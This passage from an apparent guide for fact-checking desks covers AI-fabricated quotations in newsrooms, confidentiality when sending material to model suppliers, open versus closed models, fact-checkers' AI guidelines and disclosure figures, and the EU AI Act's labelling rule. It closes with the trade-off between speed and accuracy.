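In October 2026, a Canadian parliamentary committee heard that chatbots had also misinformed voters, Global News reported in *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* (Karadeglija, 2026). According to the article, a political scientist at McGill University explained that Quebec's news outlets do not let chatbots read their content, so voters could not get the most accurate and current information. The outlets understandably want to protect their work, so the safeguard has to come from the chatbot. When it has no current source for a question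 about voting, it should decline to answer and send the voter to the election authority.

### When a newsroom prints an invented quotation

On 14 April 2026 *The New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who switched parties "turncoats" in a March speech. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* records that the quotation appeared in print on page A7 and stayed online until 1 May. The quotation was a model's summary of Poilievre's views, which the model had presented as his words. The editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), faulted the reporter for not verifying the tool's output.

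Someone should have found each quotation in a recording or transcript before publication. Reader feedback also seems to have failed as a safeguard. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* reports that the day after publication, a reader asked the reporter on social media where the quotation came from, because it was not in the speeches Poilievre gave in March. The correction came 16 days later. A reader's specific doubt about a quotation should go straight to an editor who did not work on the article.

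A written policy is not enough to prevent misuse of AI tools. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article that attributed AI-fabricated quotations to a real person. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) acknowledged that the site had for years covered the risks of overreliance on AI tools and that its own policy reflected those risks. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases, reports that the Australian site Crikey took down several articles because a writer had used ChatGPT for editing, against the site's strict rules.

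These rules depended on each writer remembering and obeying them. An editor can enforce a quotation rule by refusing to sign off until the writer attaches the recording or transcript for each quotation. That takes a few minutes per article, and it works whether the invented words came from a model, a bad translation or a tired reporter.

### What may leave the newsroom

Before sending text to an outside supplier's model, a desk should ask who would suffer if that text became public.

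Published articles, official statistics and viral videos can go to any supplier the desk has approved. Unpublished drafts and notes can go only to a supplier whose contract bars it from training on them and requires it to delete them after a fixed time. Anything that could identify a confidential source should not go to an outside supplier, nor should leaked documents or interviews that the desk has promised to protect. Deleting the source's name is often not enough, because a detail such as "a nurse who joined the night shift in March" may identify the person to anyone at the hospital.

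The question itself can also reveal what a desk is investigating. If a reporter asks an outside chatbot whether a particular minister has ever met a particular arms dealer, the supplier now has a record of that question. Web searches leave the same kind of record, so a desk that runs a model on its own computer for secrecy should also switch off the model's search tool.

Running a model locally keeps the text on the organisation's own machines and stops a supplier from changing the model without notice. For *The Implications of Open Generative Models in Human-Centered Data Science Work* (2024), which examines why fact-checkers do or don't choose open models, Wolfe and Mitra interviewed 24 people, mostly engineers, researchers and managers, at 20 organisations in 15 countries. They define an *open* model as one that an organisation can download, run without contacting a supplier, share and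 keep at a fixed version, and whose developer discloses what was in the training data. Some models meet every condition except disclosure of the training data, and these protect sources just as well.

Most participants preferred open models. One said their organisation handled "very sensitive material" from investigations and did not want companies to train on it. Another had used OpenAI's models to build a transcription tool for the whole fact-checking community, but had not deployed it because so many colleagues worried about sending important interviews to OpenAI. Participants also feared depending on one company. One called the sudden dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive "an eye opener". Some wanted a model that would deal with hateful posts, which commercial models often avoided discussing.

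Yet most of them used closed models, mainly OpenAI's. They all considered GPT-4 the best general-purpose model, and one found that open models did poorly in languages other than English. Closed models were also easier to connect to other software, and participants considered them safer for public use. One participant had no financial reason to switch because they paid OpenAI only a couple of dollars a month. Others believed they would lose readers and income if they didn't join the big companies' platforms.

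The participants were comparing GPT-4 with models such as Llama 2. Both are long out of date, so the gap in quality may have closed, and a desk can check by running a current open model on its own test claims. The shortage of staff is more likely to have lasted, because someone has to install the model, update it and secure the computer it runs on. If that computer holds leaked documents, its theft could expose them just as a careless supplier could.

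A small desk could use a local model to transcribe interviews and search leaked documents, and a commercial one for public material. Some participants already preferred small open models trained for a single task because they were cheaper and more accurate at it.

### What fact-checkers' own rules require

The International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles requires signatories to disclose their methods, corrections policy, funding and ownership. They must also document and source each check well enough for others to replicate it. A chatbot's answer cannot meet that standard by itself, since another person may ask the same question and get a different reply, so the published evidence has to support the verdict without the model.

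Organisations' own guidelines address AI more directly. Cazzamatta compared 18 sets of guidelines with fact-checkers' accounts of their work. The guidelines call for human oversight, openness about the use of AI and awareness of its risks. The accounts largely agreed with them, which is reassuring, but the *Times* and Ars Technica cases show that a newsroom can believe in its guidelines and still publish something that breaks them.

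In the network's survey, 50.4% of organisations had formal guidelines for AI, up from 32% a year earlier, and another 27% were writing them. Among those with guidelines, 79.8% included ethical standards such as disclosure.

It is harder to interpret the figures on whether fact-checkers tell readers about their use of AI. Of the 130 organisations that answered the question, 40% tell readers when AI plays a significant part in producing a check, 4.6% do not, and 51.5%, or about 67 organisations, called the question not applicable. Only about seven organisations in the whole survey use no AI, so most of the 67 must use it somewhere but not regard it as significant. Some are surely right, for instance if they only use it to suggest headlines, but others may be relying on a machine translation of a check's key document, which would be a significant use.

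A desk can avoid this ambiguity by disclosing any use of a language model that affected the evidence, the verdict or the wording. A useful note is specific: "We used a language model to transcribe the podcast. A reporter compared the transcript with the recording." A general notice that AI "may have assisted" does not give readers useful information.

Corrections need the same precision. *Beyond compliance* (2026) examined how European fact-checkers correct their own errors. Of about 300 corrections, 65.8% did not make clear who was responsible and 37.5% did not explain the cause. These figures may overstate the problem, because 78.6% of the corrections concerned only typographical errors and updates, and few readers want to know who was responsible for those. After a serious error, though, the desk should publish what was wrong, what is right, how the mistake happened and which check failed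 to catch it. If a model produced the error, the desk should disclose that without using it as an excuse.

### The European Union's disclosure rule

If an AI system generates or alters text that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires whoever uses the system to tell readers that the text is artificial. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). A later deadline, 2 December 2026, concerned only the machine-readable marks that developers must add to the output of older systems.

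In guidelines dated 20 July, the European Commission (2026) interpreted public interest to include politics, public health, public services and consumer safety, so almost every fact-check falls under the rule. The rule exempts text that meets two conditions: a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

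The Commission interprets the first condition strictly. Reviewers must have relevant knowledge and deliberately examine the substance of the text, at minimum checking its facts. An editor must have real authority to change or reject it. Spelling checks, quick approvals, reviews by another AI system and policies that exist only on paper do not count. To meet the second condition, the publisher should also make the name and contact details of the responsible person or organisation easy to find.

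The exception depends on whether the model is used before or after sign-off. Suppose the editors approve the article about the candidate's video, and a colleague then has a model rewrite it as a summary for the website. The Commission treats a substantive change after sign-off as new AI text, so the desk must label the summary or have someone review it again. A machine translation of the article is exempt only if a person has reviewed the translation. The safest routine is to finish all work with the model before the final sign-off.

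Under the guidelines, a chatbot's answer is not a published text if only the person who asked can see it. Chatbots come under a different part of the law, which requires the system to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI. Neither this duty nor the one for published text requires the answer to be correct.

A breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €400,000 would face at most €12,000. Publishers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code, described in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), or by other means. The guidelines are the Commission's first interpretation and may change as courts and regulators gain experience.

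A desk that reviews its checks properly will rarely have to label anything under this rule. The law therefore doesn't settle whether the desk should tell readers that AI drafted a reviewed check. The 40% of organisations that do tell readers are in many cases doing more than the law would require.

### Whether strict rules are too slow

One objection to these safeguards is that they slow fact-checkers down when speed matters most. Even a perfect article about the candidate's video is of little use if it comes out on Monday. Waiting for a second editor also gives false material more time to spread. *The Great Retreat*, a paper by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), cites a study of six platforms in four EU countries. Low-credibility accounts generally drew more engagement per post per thousand followers than credible ones, up to eight times more on YouTube and seven times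 more on Facebook.

The rules add little work overall if few checks are high-stakes. Suppose five in 100 checks are level 3, and each takes four hours instead of the one hour needed to review a model's draft. The rules then add 15 hours per 100 checks. But this only partly answers the objection, because all of those hours are added to the most urgent checks.

Whether to accept the delay depends on two harms. Let *B* be the benefit of publishing a correct verdict in time and *H* the harm of publishing a wrong one. If *p* is the chance that the verdict is right, publishing now is better than staying silent when:

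*p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If a wrong verdict would do as much harm as a right one would do good, the desk should publish once it is more than 50% sure. If it would do nine times as much harm, the desk needs to be more than 90% sure. People who want faster checks tend to think a right verdict does a lot of good, because an unchallenged lie can change votes, while those who want stricter checks worry that a false verdict from a trusted fact-checker may change votes too, and that a correction after the polls close would come too late. No desk can measure the good and harm exactly, but editors who write down rough values will at least discover what they disagree about.

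A desk that is not ready to publish a verdict can also report what it has established so far and add to it as the calls come in. EFCSN recommends combining community notes with professional checks to gain both speed and accuracy, although it considers current notes largely ineffective because they are often late and rarely become visible. EFCSN represents fact-checkers, who would benefit from such a scheme, but the delays it criticizes are still a reason not to rely on community notes alone.

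Preparation can prevent much of the delay. Before an election, the desk can collect every campaign press officer's mobile number, agree which editors are on call each night, and find an audio and video specialist who will take calls on weekends. The assistant can keep searching while the reporter waits for people to call back.

Some high-stakes checks are quick even under the strictest rules. If a post gives the wrong date for the vote, one person can open the election authority's website, a second can phone the authority to confirm that the page is current, and two editors can approve a correction within 15 minutes.
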